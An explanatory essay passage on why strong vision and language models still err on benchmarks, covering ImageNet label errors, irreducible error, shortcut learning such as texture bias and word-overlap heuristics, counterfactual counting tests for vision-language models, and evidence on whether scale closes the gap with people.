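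In 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects that Tsipras and colleagues studied, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the official label. Models still matched the official label on these images far more often than random choice would. For example, when an image labeled "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, also shows a military uniform, annotators tend to choose the uniform, while models answer "pickelhaube". The label comes from the search that found the picture. Searches for the helmet return many pictures with uniforms, but searches for uniforms return far fewer with the helmet, so a model can learn to answer "pickelhaube" whenever both appear.

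I think the inference is right in direction, though nobody has measured the size of the effect. EVA-02 is 16 points more accurate than GPT-5.4 where the official label is right and 10 points less accurate where it is wrong. If the wrongly labelled images were merely harder, the better classifier should still have been ahead on them. The two kinds of model can't be compared directly on how often they repeat wrong labels, because GPT-5.4's figures don't give a minimum for this.

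Two other things could exaggerate the contrast. Some of the new labels must be mistaken, and a mistaken correction counts against the more accurate model more often. The annotators also saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and text. In a second round of checking, which is still under way, the suggestions come from multimodal models. Volkov and colleagues concede that such suggestions may influence annotators.

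This result gives evidence both for and against the view that the test is at fault. By the official labels, EVA-02 makes about 4,171 errors on these images. In only 1,393 of them is the label correct and the model's answer not in the image at all. The other two thirds involve either a wrong label or an answer that named another object in the image. But EVA-02 still makes about 4,147 errors after the labels are corrected, because the bad labels had hidden about as many real errors as they had added false ones.

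### Why harder tests collect wrong labels

When models do well on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the items that models still get wrong. Guo examined what such a filter selects. On 1,892 validation images, none of the study's 66 supervised classifiers gave the official label. ReImageNet has a definite annotation for 1,833 of these images, and the official label is wrong on 61% of those. Under the 2020 labels, the figure would be 69%. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. The builder of a hard test would want images that have one labelled object and a correct label, and in which no model names anything present. Only 204 images, or 11%, meet this description.

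The share of wrong labels among the images that pass such a filter follows from simple counting. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c the share of wrongly labelled images that pass, and f the share of all images that pass. Out of N images, πcN are wrongly labelled and pass, and fN pass in total. The share of wrong labels among those that pass is therefore

θ = πc/f.

Here 11.1% of the images are wrongly labelled (π), a little below 12% because Guo leaves out images that the annotators were unsure about. All 66 models were marked wrong on 3.8% of the images (f), and 61% of those were wrongly labelled (θ). Solving for c gives about 0.21, so all 66 models were marked wrong on about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images. The same calculation for correctly labelled images, 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, gives 1.7%. All 66 models were therefore about twelve times as likely to be marked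 wrong on an image if its label was wrong.

A filter that uses one classifier, a ResNet-50, passes a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have a wrong label, which puts c at about 0.63. Going from one classifier to 66 makes f more than six times smaller but c only three times smaller, so θ more than doubles. Adding models removes correctly labelled images quickly, because eventually one of the models recognises the object, but it removes a wrongly labelled image only when some model makes the same mistake as the label. This happens often. A c of 0.21 means that at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the wrong official answer on about four out of five wrongly labelled images.

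Hard tests don't have to contain this many wrong labels. ImageNet-A also consists of photographs that a classifier failed on, but its builders then had people pick out clear images of single objects. One annotator checked a sample for Guo and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images they could decide on, about the same rate as in ImageNet.

The 61% applies only to images that every model gets wrong, which are a small and unusual part of any one model's errors, so it is not the share of a good model's errors caused by wrong labels. Guo also looked at the errors that remain after the labels are checked. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers failed on 5,735 images, and 36 other models reached 22% accuracy on these. About half of those 36 models' errors were on images with wrong labels. On the 444 images where both relabellings agree that the labelled class is the only one present, the same models'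 accuracy doubled to 44%, but they still got most of the images wrong.

These results come from a single-author preprint. The author had AI coding agents run the experiments and has not yet released the data. Other researchers should be able to repeat the central count, because it requires little more than the public models and the two relabellings.

### A panel reviews 676 mistakes

Relabelling a whole test set doesn't explain why a model got a particular image wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed by hand every remaining mistake made by ViT-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that was among the best of 2022. The model scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes, on the multi-label answer key that Shankar and colleagues had made for about 20,000 validation images.

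In 221 of these, the model had given an answer that no earlier model had given for that image, so nobody had judged it. Five reviewers, all co-authors of the paper, looked at each one along with the class's other validation images and a labelling guide, and discussed every case they disagreed on. In one photograph, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, found that taxis there look just like that car, and accepted the answer.

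The reviewers overturned 140 of the 221 mistakes in this round. They then reviewed all the others, including answers that the earlier panel had rejected, and the number overturned rose to 298. In each of these cases, the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the official label was bad. That left 378 mistakes, for an accuracy of 97.9%. The paper's title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that the model had called a bagel.

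Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the 378 into four categories:

| Category | Mistakes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion with a similar class | 242 | 64.0% | "sundial" for a wall clock |
| Similar class, but the object is not in ImageNet's list | 54 | 14.3% | "hamster" for a chinchilla, in an image labelled "syringe" |
| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest something absent | 52 | 13.8% | "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer |
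| Untypical example of its class | 30 | 7.9% | "hamper" for an odd-looking stove |

They also rated how bad each mistake was. A major mistake is one that a person who understands the classes would find obviously wrong, such as labeling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees is a minor mistake, because both are large white dogs. They rated 40.7% of the 378 mistakes as major, which is about 154 images, or one in every 130 that the model classified.

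The mistakes that remained after review are the main evidence that some of the remaining errors are real, because the review favoured the model. The reviewers could see the model's answer while they judged it, which tends to make an answer look more plausible, and they counted unclear cases as correct. The mistakes that remain are therefore hard to blame on the labels. A second model, Greedy Soups, had similar results, with 249 mistakes after review, 35.7% of them major. Five people who are not experts on animals judged which mistakes were major, so the exact percentage means little, but it would have to be badly wrong for no real errors to remain.

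The method can also only lower the error count, because Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only the images on which the model disagreed with the answer key. They missed any image that the model and the key got wrong in the same way. ReImageNet covers every image, and by its labels EVA-02 made that kind of mistake at least 1,372 times. That result is for a different model and answer key, but the count of 378 errors is probably too low.

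Cleaning up a few bad classes would not remove the remaining errors, because no pair of classes accounts for more than five of the confusions and most pairs occur only once or twice. Some major mistakes are also avoidable. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake, and another model from the same year, a fine-tuned CoCa, classified 42 of them correctly.

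### Automating the review

A panel of five can't repeat this for every new model. Peychev and colleagues wrote a program that sorts errors into much the same categories and ran it on 962 models. The program checks possible explanations for each error, starting with the most harmless, and stops when one fits.

Peychev and colleagues' method first accepts any answer that is a synonym of a correct label or a broader term for it, then any other object on the multi-label answer key. It counts all other answers as errors. The researchers had sorted most of the 1,000 classes into 161 groups whose members an untrained person might confuse, and an error is fine-grained if the answer is in the same group as a correct label.

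Objects outside ImageNet's list of classes are harder to identify because the labels don't include them. The program retrieves the ten training images that look most like the misclassified one. If any of them belongs to the same group as the model's answer, the misclassified image probably contains something similar to that answer. The program then collects related names from WordNet, including names that are not ImageNet classes, and has an image–text model choose the one that best matches the image. If that name is not an ImageNet class, the program records an out-of-list error.

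Peychev and colleagues identify untypical examples using the list that Vasudevan and colleagues made. Peychev and colleagues attribute an error to spurious correlation if the wrong answer and a correct label often occur together in other images, as skis and ski masks do. They call errors that fit none of these explanations "model failures" and consider them the most serious.

The program left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes unexplained. Its classifications matched the human panel's for 73.1% of the other 316. That is decent agreement, but most of it comes from the largest category. The panel attributed 52 mistakes to spurious correlation, and the program put only seven of them in that category. It classed 23 as model failures and the rest as confusions between similar things. I would trust it to count fine-grained errors but not spurious correlations.

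Across the 962 models, the unexplained share of errors falls as accuracy rises. This gives some support to the view that the test is at fault, since confusions between similar classes often result from how someone drew the boundary between them. For animals and other organisms, such confusions explain up to 88% of a model's errors on the multi-label key. For man-made objects they explain at most half, and spurious correlations account for a growing share of the errors as accuracy rises, up to 15%. An explained error can still be the model's fault, as when it answers "ski" for a correctly labeled image because the image shows a ski mask and a mountain.

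### Irreducible error

Some errors would remain even if nobody had made a labelling mistake. When a photograph is so blurred that informed people disagree about what it shows, no model can reliably predict which answer became the official label. The Bayes error, or irreducible error, is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach.

The irreducible error of a test, which more training data cannot lower, is easy to calculate when there are two classes. Let c be the probability that a randomly chosen labeller calls a given photograph "cat" and not "dog". The best guess is the more likely label, and it is wrong with probability min(c, 1 − c). The irreducible error is the average of min(c, 1 − c) over all the items in the test. If four photographs have c equal to 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.6, the best guess is wrong with probability 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, so the irreducible error is 12.5%.

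This estimate needs several votes for each item. With a single vote, c appears to be 0 or 1, so the estimated irreducible error is zero. Even 50 votes give a slight underestimate. If people are evenly split on a photograph, the less popular answer will get about 44% of 50 votes on average, not 50%, because chance usually puts one answer ahead.

CIFAR-10H has about this many votes per image, with roughly 50 human answers for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, the benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. (With ten classes, min(c, 1 − c) becomes one minus the share of the most common answer.) The most common answer differs from the official label on 0.8% of the images. The best of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Guo tested also has an error rate of 0.8%, but Guo's other results suggest that bad labels don't account for all of its errors. A typical classifier in the study gave the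 wrong official answer on about half of the wrongly labelled images, so those answers were counted as correct. Of the few images that all of the best classifiers got wrong, only about half had a wrong label.

A wrong label and an ambiguous image are different faults. If 50 people all call an image a fly but its label is "bee", the image adds nothing to irreducible error, and the label can be corrected. Correcting the label doesn't help if they split 25 to 25.

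Disagreement also depends on who is voting. Most people would split on whether a dog is a kuvasz or a Great Pyrenees, but a dog-show judge might be able to tell the breeds apart, and so might a model that has seen thousands of both. An irreducible error estimated from untrained voters limits only how well a model can predict untrained voters. A model scored against an expert's labels could have a lower error without anything being wrong.

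ImageNet has duplicate classes, which cause errors that experts can't remove. Guo counts 14 pairs, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They cover 1,400 validation images, so a model that could not tell the duplicates apart would get about 700 images wrong under top-1 scoring, or 1.4% of the whole set. Tsipras and colleagues found several pairs of similar classes that none of their models could separate much better than chance. These errors disappear when the scoring treats duplicates as one class, as ReImageNet's does.

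### Cleaned language benchmarks

Tests with written answers have the same problem. VQA v2 is a set of questions about pictures, and ten people answered each question. For 19% of the questions in a large sample, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. The share was 66% among the questions that all six models in Guo's study failed.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues revised examples from 15 popular language benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous answers. The leading models were already close to the maximum score on many of these benchmarks. On the cleaned versions, the best models of early 2025 still failed some simple tasks, including elementary-school maths word problems, so not all of the remaining errors were faults of the tests. Those failures had been hard to see before the cleaning, because a model that scores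 95% on a test with 5% bad answers may be making no mistakes or quite a few.

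## The view that remaining errors show the model learned other features

Some of a good model's errors remain after people correct the test's labels. One explanation is that the model learned something other than the category its developers had in mind. If the background or surface pattern predicts the label nearly as well as the object does, a model that uses only that cue will score nearly as well as one that recognises the object.

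### A cue that is right 97% of the time

Suppose a test consists of 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. All but 15 of the cows stand on grass and all but 15 of the camels on sand, with the exceptions reversed, so the ground matches the animal in 97% of the photographs. One classifier, the ground model, uses only the ground, labelling grass "cow" and sand "camel". Another, the animal model, recognises the animals and gets a random 3% of them wrong, whatever they are standing on.

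| | Ground model | Animal model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 photographs | 97% | 97% |
| 970 where ground and animal agree | 100% | 97% |
| 30 where they conflict | 0% | 97% |
| A new set where the ground is unrelated to the animal | 50% | 97% |

Both models make 30 errors, so they have the same overall score, but they differ in which photographs they get wrong. The ground model's errors are all cows on sand and camels on grass, while about 29 of the animal model's errors are cows on grass and camels on sand. Supporters of this view care so much about the last few percent because these differences are also evidence of how each model reaches its correct answers. The ground model classifies 970 photographs correctly without recognising an animal in any of them.

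Real models usually combine several cues. If a cue agrees with the class in a fraction r of the items and a model has accuracy A, the model must be right on at least (A − r)/(1 − r) of the items where cue and class conflict. If r is 97%, a model that scores 98.5% gets at least half of the conflicting items right, and one that scores 99% gets at least two thirds. A model that scores exactly 97% could get anywhere from none to all of them right.

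Researchers call the ground in this example a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label on the test set but does not define the category. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that related problems occur in comparative psychology, education and linguistics. Testing on held-out photographs does not expose a shortcut if the developer splits one collection at random, because the ground then matches the animal about as often in the test set as in the training set.

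### Shape against texture

ImageNet has no single cue as obvious as grass or sand, but small surface details predict its labels surprisingly well. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested networks that classify an image using only small patches, without information about how the patches are arranged. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of an animal, such a network reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

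To test whether ordinary networks actually rely on texture, Geirhos and colleagues ran a cue-conflict experiment, using images in which shape and texture belong to different classes. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday classes such as cat, car and bottle. They also used 48 texture images, three per class. A texture image might show elephant skin or, for a man-made object, many bottles side by side. They used only images that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

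They then combined pairs of images by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its layout matches one source and its fine-grained statistics match another. For example, a cat and a patch of elephant skin become a cat covered in grey, wrinkled hide. They made 1,280 such images. People saw each one for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The networks received the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories.

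Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture).

If a model names the shape class for 12 images, the texture class for 48 and something else for 40, its shape bias is 12/60, or 20%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, and 17.2% and 42.9% for the two other networks. When shown the cat with elephant skin, people mostly answer "cat", while ResNet-50 answers "Indian elephant".

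Geirhos and colleagues also changed the training data. They repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its shape bias was 81%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with people, because the architecture stayed the same and only the usefulness of the texture cue changed. The ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 16.4% top-5 accuracy on the repainted images, while the new network reached 82.6% on ordinary ones. Training without the texture cue did lower top-1 accuracy on ImageNet itself, from 76.1% to 60.2%.

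Larger models later came much closer to people on this measure. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their model ViT-22B, trained on about four billion images, had a shape bias of 87%.

### Doubts about the shape-bias score

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether the cue-conflict test measures what its name suggests. They point out that the texture sources also carry colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer spreads the texture over both the object and the background, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

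Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 classes. To disturb an object's overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shapes of parts, such as ears and wheels. They smoothed out surface detail with a filter that preserved most edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

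| | Overall shape disturbed | Part shapes disturbed | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A model that recognised objects mainly by texture should stay accurate when an image is cut into tiles and shuffled, because each tile keeps its texture. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on shuffled images, but only a fifth when the texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, showed nearly the same pattern of losses as people.

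This method has problems, several of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Shuffling creates edges between tiles that ordinary photographs don't have, and a network may fail because of these edges. Modern training often blanks out parts of images, which could make shuffled images more similar to a network's training data without changing which features it relies on. Burgert and colleagues also chose the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the results describe typical images and may not hold for the unusual ones where errors remain.

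Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often can't recognise the cues in the original images. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. They also object to the formula for shape bias. A model that names the shape for 8% of images and the texture for 2% gets the same score as a model with 80% and 20%, although the first hardly recognises anything. A model's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at texture, even if it is no better at shape.

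Their replacement has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes are recognisable mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten by texture, such as strawberries, and each image contains only one of the two cues. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct class's position among the model's answers, so a correct class in second place scores 1/2. By this measure, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, or about even, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The new figure depends on the choice of classes, since it compares how well a model recognises clocks with how well it recognises strawberries. More usefully, among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones were better with both cues.

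Some researchers now use the older test more cautiously. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a large shift towards shape answers after a new kind of training but, citing Burgert and colleagues, describes it only as a change of preference. A model can prefer shape when the cues conflict and still need texture to classify ordinary photographs.

The networks of the 2010s differed from people, since the basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did under every change Burgert and colleagues tested. But "texture" was probably the wrong name for much of what those networks relied on. It is easier to show that a model uses features people don't rely on than to identify those features.

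### Sentences that share all their words

A language model can use a shortcut too. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. In the training data of MNLI, a standard benchmark for this task, they found that this rule gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261, so it is right about 89% of the time when it applies.

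They then used templates to write a test set of 30,000 new pairs, called HANS. All the pairs fit the word-overlap rule, but the first sentence implies the second in only half of them. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. The rule would score 50% on HANS, like the ground model on its new set.

BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, BERT and three older models were nearly always right when the answer was "yes", but on most types of pairs where the answer was "no", they were right less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to the training data, the models improved considerably. The models were able to learn the distinction, but the original data did little to teach it, with only 261 counterexamples among several hundred thousand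 pairs.

HANS tests for shortcuts that researchers already suspect. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general approach in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked experts on ten datasets to make small edits to test items, usually edits that changed the correct answer. An expert might change a few words of a favourable film review to make it unfavourable while keeping its length, style and subject. A model that relies on style or subject will repeat its old answer. Models did worse on these contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

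### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined how such models had learned. Developers had often taken the X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and those of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the two collections also predicted the disease in the training data.

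DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data put together this way and measured the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The networks scored above 0.99 on new images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

This drop could have had other causes, such as differences between the patients. DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Besides the lungs, the maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place in a corner to mark left or right. A second network, trained to make an X-ray from one group look like one from the other, changed the same markers and edges. The researchers then swapped markers between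 images, and the models' scores changed.

They also warn that testing at another hospital may not expose the shortcut. If the new hospital also uses one type of scanner for its sickest patients, for instance, the shortcut will work there too, and accuracy will stay high.

### Familiar objects with an unusual count

Multimodal models, which don't learn from a fixed list of labelled photographs, can rely on what they have learned about familiar things and neglect the image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of well-known things with one detail changed, such as a three-legged chicken, a five-legged puma or an Adidas shoe with a fourth stripe. They also altered flags, chessboards, optical illusions and board-game grids, and drew patterned grids in which one cell broke the pattern. People rejected any generated image that was poor or debatable.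 The researchers asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and on questions about animal legs it was 2.12%. On average, 75.70% of the models' answers would have been correct for the unaltered images. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so the test is hard for some people too.

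An answer that matches the usual count could also come from poor counting. If someone adds one leg to a puma and the model overlooks one, it will answer "four" without relying on any knowledge of pumas. Further experiments by Vo and colleagues make this explanation less likely. When they removed the background, accuracy rose by 21 points and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%. When they wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture, accuracy fell by two to six points, although the stripes were as easy to count as before. They also trained a simple classifier on the internal outputs of image encoders, the components that process the picture, which identified the leg count correctly 95% of the time. The information about the extra leg had therefore reached the model, but its final answer did not reflect it.

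Some newer models may do much better on this benchmark. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* claims industry-leading results on it. AnotherWrapper, a model and price comparison site, lists 83.6% for the later Seed 2.1 Pro, but this figure is second-hand and unconfirmed. The benchmark has been public since 2025, so part of any improvement could come from training on similar pictures.

New images are therefore a better test of whether the weakness is gone. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in one edited part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions with reasoning switched off. The table shows accuracy in percent.

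| | Usual count | Altered count |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25) | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | not given here | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | not given here | 62.1 |

The human figures come from majority votes, so a single person would probably score somewhat lower. The models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their answers about altered images and some other wrong count in 11.4%, so 77% of their errors matched the usual count. They gave the usual count about two thirds of the time when a part was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy by only 3.8 points.

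Other tests from 2026 gave similar results, with some exceptions. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of original images and 15.1% of edited ones, and nearly all its errors on the edited images matched the usual count. On industrial images, however, it did better on the edited versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), so the effect depends on the subject. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 17.8% and 31.3% for six recent models on its own test. But that test includes only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered wrongly, so the scores don't show how often models fail on unusual images in general.

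### From an error to its cause

A list of errors can suggest a shortcut but can't prove that the model used it. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs, chosen at random, have the wrong label. A model that recognises every animal correctly will then be marked wrong on those ten. Nearly all of them will be pictures such as a cow on grass labelled "camel", because most animals stand on their usual ground. In these pictures the ground conflicts with the label, which is also where the ground model makes its errors.

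Even with correct labels, unusual items tend to differ from the rest in several ways. A camel on grass may be in a zoo, behind a fence and partly hidden, and any of these could have caused the error. There are also few such items. With only 30 conflicting photographs, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 50% is about 18 points either way.

Judging the errors by eye has similar limits. The panel that reviewed ViT-3B's mistakes attributed about one in seven to spurious correlation, but reviewers can only recognise shortcuts that are visible to people. If a model confuses two similar dog breeds because it relies on the texture of their coats, the mistake looks like an ordinary mix-up.

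A heat map narrows down the location of a feature but does not identify it. If it highlights a cat's body, the model might be using the outline, the fur or the colour. Attention is a number inside the model that sets how much each part of the image contributes. Alzahrani and colleagues found that attention to the ears or legs being counted was lower when models wrongly gave the usual count. That finding alone could mean that low attention is a cause of the wrong answer or a side effect of it. When the researchers increased the attention, the models gave the usual count less often, which suggests that low attention is at least partly a cause.

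A more reliable method is to use the errors to form hypotheses, then test them by editing the inputs. If the ground model's errors suggest that it uses the ground, a researcher can cut out every animal, paste it onto the other kind of ground and run the model again. The correct answers stay the same, so if the model's answer changes, it must have depended on something in the edit. The ground model would change all of its answers, while the animal model would change almost none. Editing also solves the problem of small numbers, because all 1,000 photographs provide evidence instead of 30.

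Editing an image to change the ground under an animal can itself cause errors, for example by leaving rough edges around the pasted animal. A control edit, such as pasting a cow from one meadow into another, disturbs the image equally without changing the suspected cue. If a model changes 14% of its answers when the ground changes and 4% under the control edit, the difference of ten percentage points can be attributed to the ground.

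Researchers can also reverse the method by keeping the cue and changing the correct answer, as in HANS, the contrast sets and the altered objects. A model that relies on the cue then gives the same answer when it should give a different one. Researchers also need to check that people can still answer correctly, because the edit may have made the item unclear. Alzahrani and colleagues' human scores provide that check. Many of the cue-conflict images would fail it for texture, judging by how little Kim and colleagues' participants agreed.

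An edit shows that a feature affects the answers to the edited items, but not how many of the errors on the original test the feature explains. Claude Sonnet 5 fails on half of the edited pictures but only about 3% of the unedited ones, where what it has learned about familiar objects helps.

### Is a useful cue a mistake?

People also use context to recognise objects, and they would be worse at it if they stopped. For example, they recognise a blurred shape on a desk as a computer mouse partly because it is next to a keyboard. One can therefore object that a cue that is right 97% of the time is good evidence, and that a model should use it.

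For some tasks the objection is clearly right. Burgert and colleagues repeated their experiment with medical and satellite images. Removing colour reduced performance most on several of the medical datasets, and smoothing texture reduced it most on the satellite ones. Pathologists look partly at the colour of a stained tissue sample, and a field differs from a residential area largely in its texture. A model that relied on outlines alone would be worse at both tasks. Shape isn't the correct feature for every task, even though people rely on it to recognise cats and bottles.

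The objection is weaker when the cue depends on how the data were collected. The letter in the corner of an X-ray predicted COVID-19 only because the two groups of images came from different places. No hospital can rely on it, because its radiographers use the same markers for all patients. Grass is an intermediate case, because it is good evidence of a cow on a farm but poor evidence in a zoo, so whether a classifier should use it depends on where the classifier will be used.

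The altered objects are the hardest case for this view, because knowledge about the world does make one answer more likely. Suppose one chicken in a million has three legs, and a quick look at a photograph gives evidence a thousand times more likely if the chicken has three legs than if it has two. The odds are still a thousand to one in favour of two legs, so "two" is the sensible answer. A model trained on ordinary photographs may have learned to answer this way, and it would rarely be wrong on them.

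But the pictures in these tests are clear, and people with the same knowledge of chickens count the legs correctly. Alzahrani and colleagues also tested the objection by telling the models that some of the images were altered and that they should count only what was there. If the models had been weighing the evidence sensibly and had just assumed that three-legged chickens are very rare, this warning should have removed most of the errors, but their average accuracy on the altered pictures rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%.

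## The view that more data and larger models close the gap

In the example of the cows and camels, a classifier that uses only the ground gets 30 of 1,000 training photographs wrong, and it could fix these errors by memorising those photographs. With a billion photographs in the same proportions, it would get 30 million wrong. That is too many to memorise, so the learning algorithm could reduce the errors only by using the animals. Researchers who expect more data and larger models to close the gap with people rely on this reasoning. They can accept that some labels are wrong and that current models use shortcuts. They think most remaining errors are on unusual inputs. Huge collections contain many such inputs, so they expect a large enough model to learn to handle them without anyone identifying the shortcuts first.

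### Fifty-two models and 90 observers

The best evidence for this view comes from artificially distorted photographs. For years, people recognised objects in noisy or faded pictures much better than networks did. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this was still true by comparing people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The comparison is usually called model-vs-human, after the software released with it.

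Twelve of the sets alter images with changes such as noise, blur, low contrast, rotation or the removal of colour, most at several strengths. The other five consist of sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and the cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. Ninety people made 85,120 judgements in a darkened room. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, then clicked on one of 16 everyday categories. They had practised on 320 undistorted images and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

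The researchers deliberately kept the viewing time short because most image networks process a picture in a single pass from input to output, and the noise pattern stops people from doing much more than that. To get one of the 16 answers from a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they averaged its probabilities over the classes in each category, such as all the breeds of dog. Their overall score leaves out undistorted images and any condition in which people got less than 20% right, which if anything favours people.

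The table shows the average accuracy of eight models, in percent. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, while vision transformers divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them.

| | Type | Training images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 1.3 million | 55.9 |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 1.3 million | 58.4 |
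| ResNet-50 (BiT-M) | convolutional | 14 million | 65.4 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | convolutional | 940 million | 67.7 |
| ViT-L | transformer | 1.3 million | 70.6 |
| ViT-L | transformer | 14 million | 73.3 |
| CLIP | transformer | 400 million | 70.8 |
| Noisy Student | convolutional | 300 million | 82.9 |

On average, the ViT-L trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people, and Noisy Student was much more accurate. The best models did better than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. Fine surface detail is missing or misleading in all five, but it is also misleading in the repainted photographs, where models did better.

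Geirhos and colleagues found that the amount of training data made the biggest difference. ResNet-152 has three times as many layers as ResNet-50 but scored only 2.5 points higher, while training a ResNet-50 on 940 million images raised its score by almost 12 points. In a regression across all 52 models, training on more than ImageNet had a clear effect on accuracy, but being a transformer had no detectable effect of its own (p = 0.86).

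That regression is fairly crude, because it treats every training set as either small or large, and only 12 of the models had a large one. More data helped most models, but in the regression the benefit depended on the type of model. In the table, ViT-L gained less than three points from ten times the data, and a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly despite CLIP's 400 million images. Model size mattered more for transformers than for ResNets. Among transformers trained on ImageNet alone, accuracy rose from 57.9% for the smallest to 70.6% for the largest, slightly above the best network trained on 940 million images.

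To test whether better labels could explain CLIP's success, the researchers had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a new ResNet-50 on those labels. The new network was no better at recognising distorted images. This counts somewhat against the idea that bad training labels hold ordinary networks back, though CLIP's labels may not have been better than the official ones.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human data from this study. A certain amount of blur can't be compared directly with a certain amount of noise, so they placed all the distortions on one scale according to how much they reduce human accuracy. They converted each accuracy p to its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and calculated

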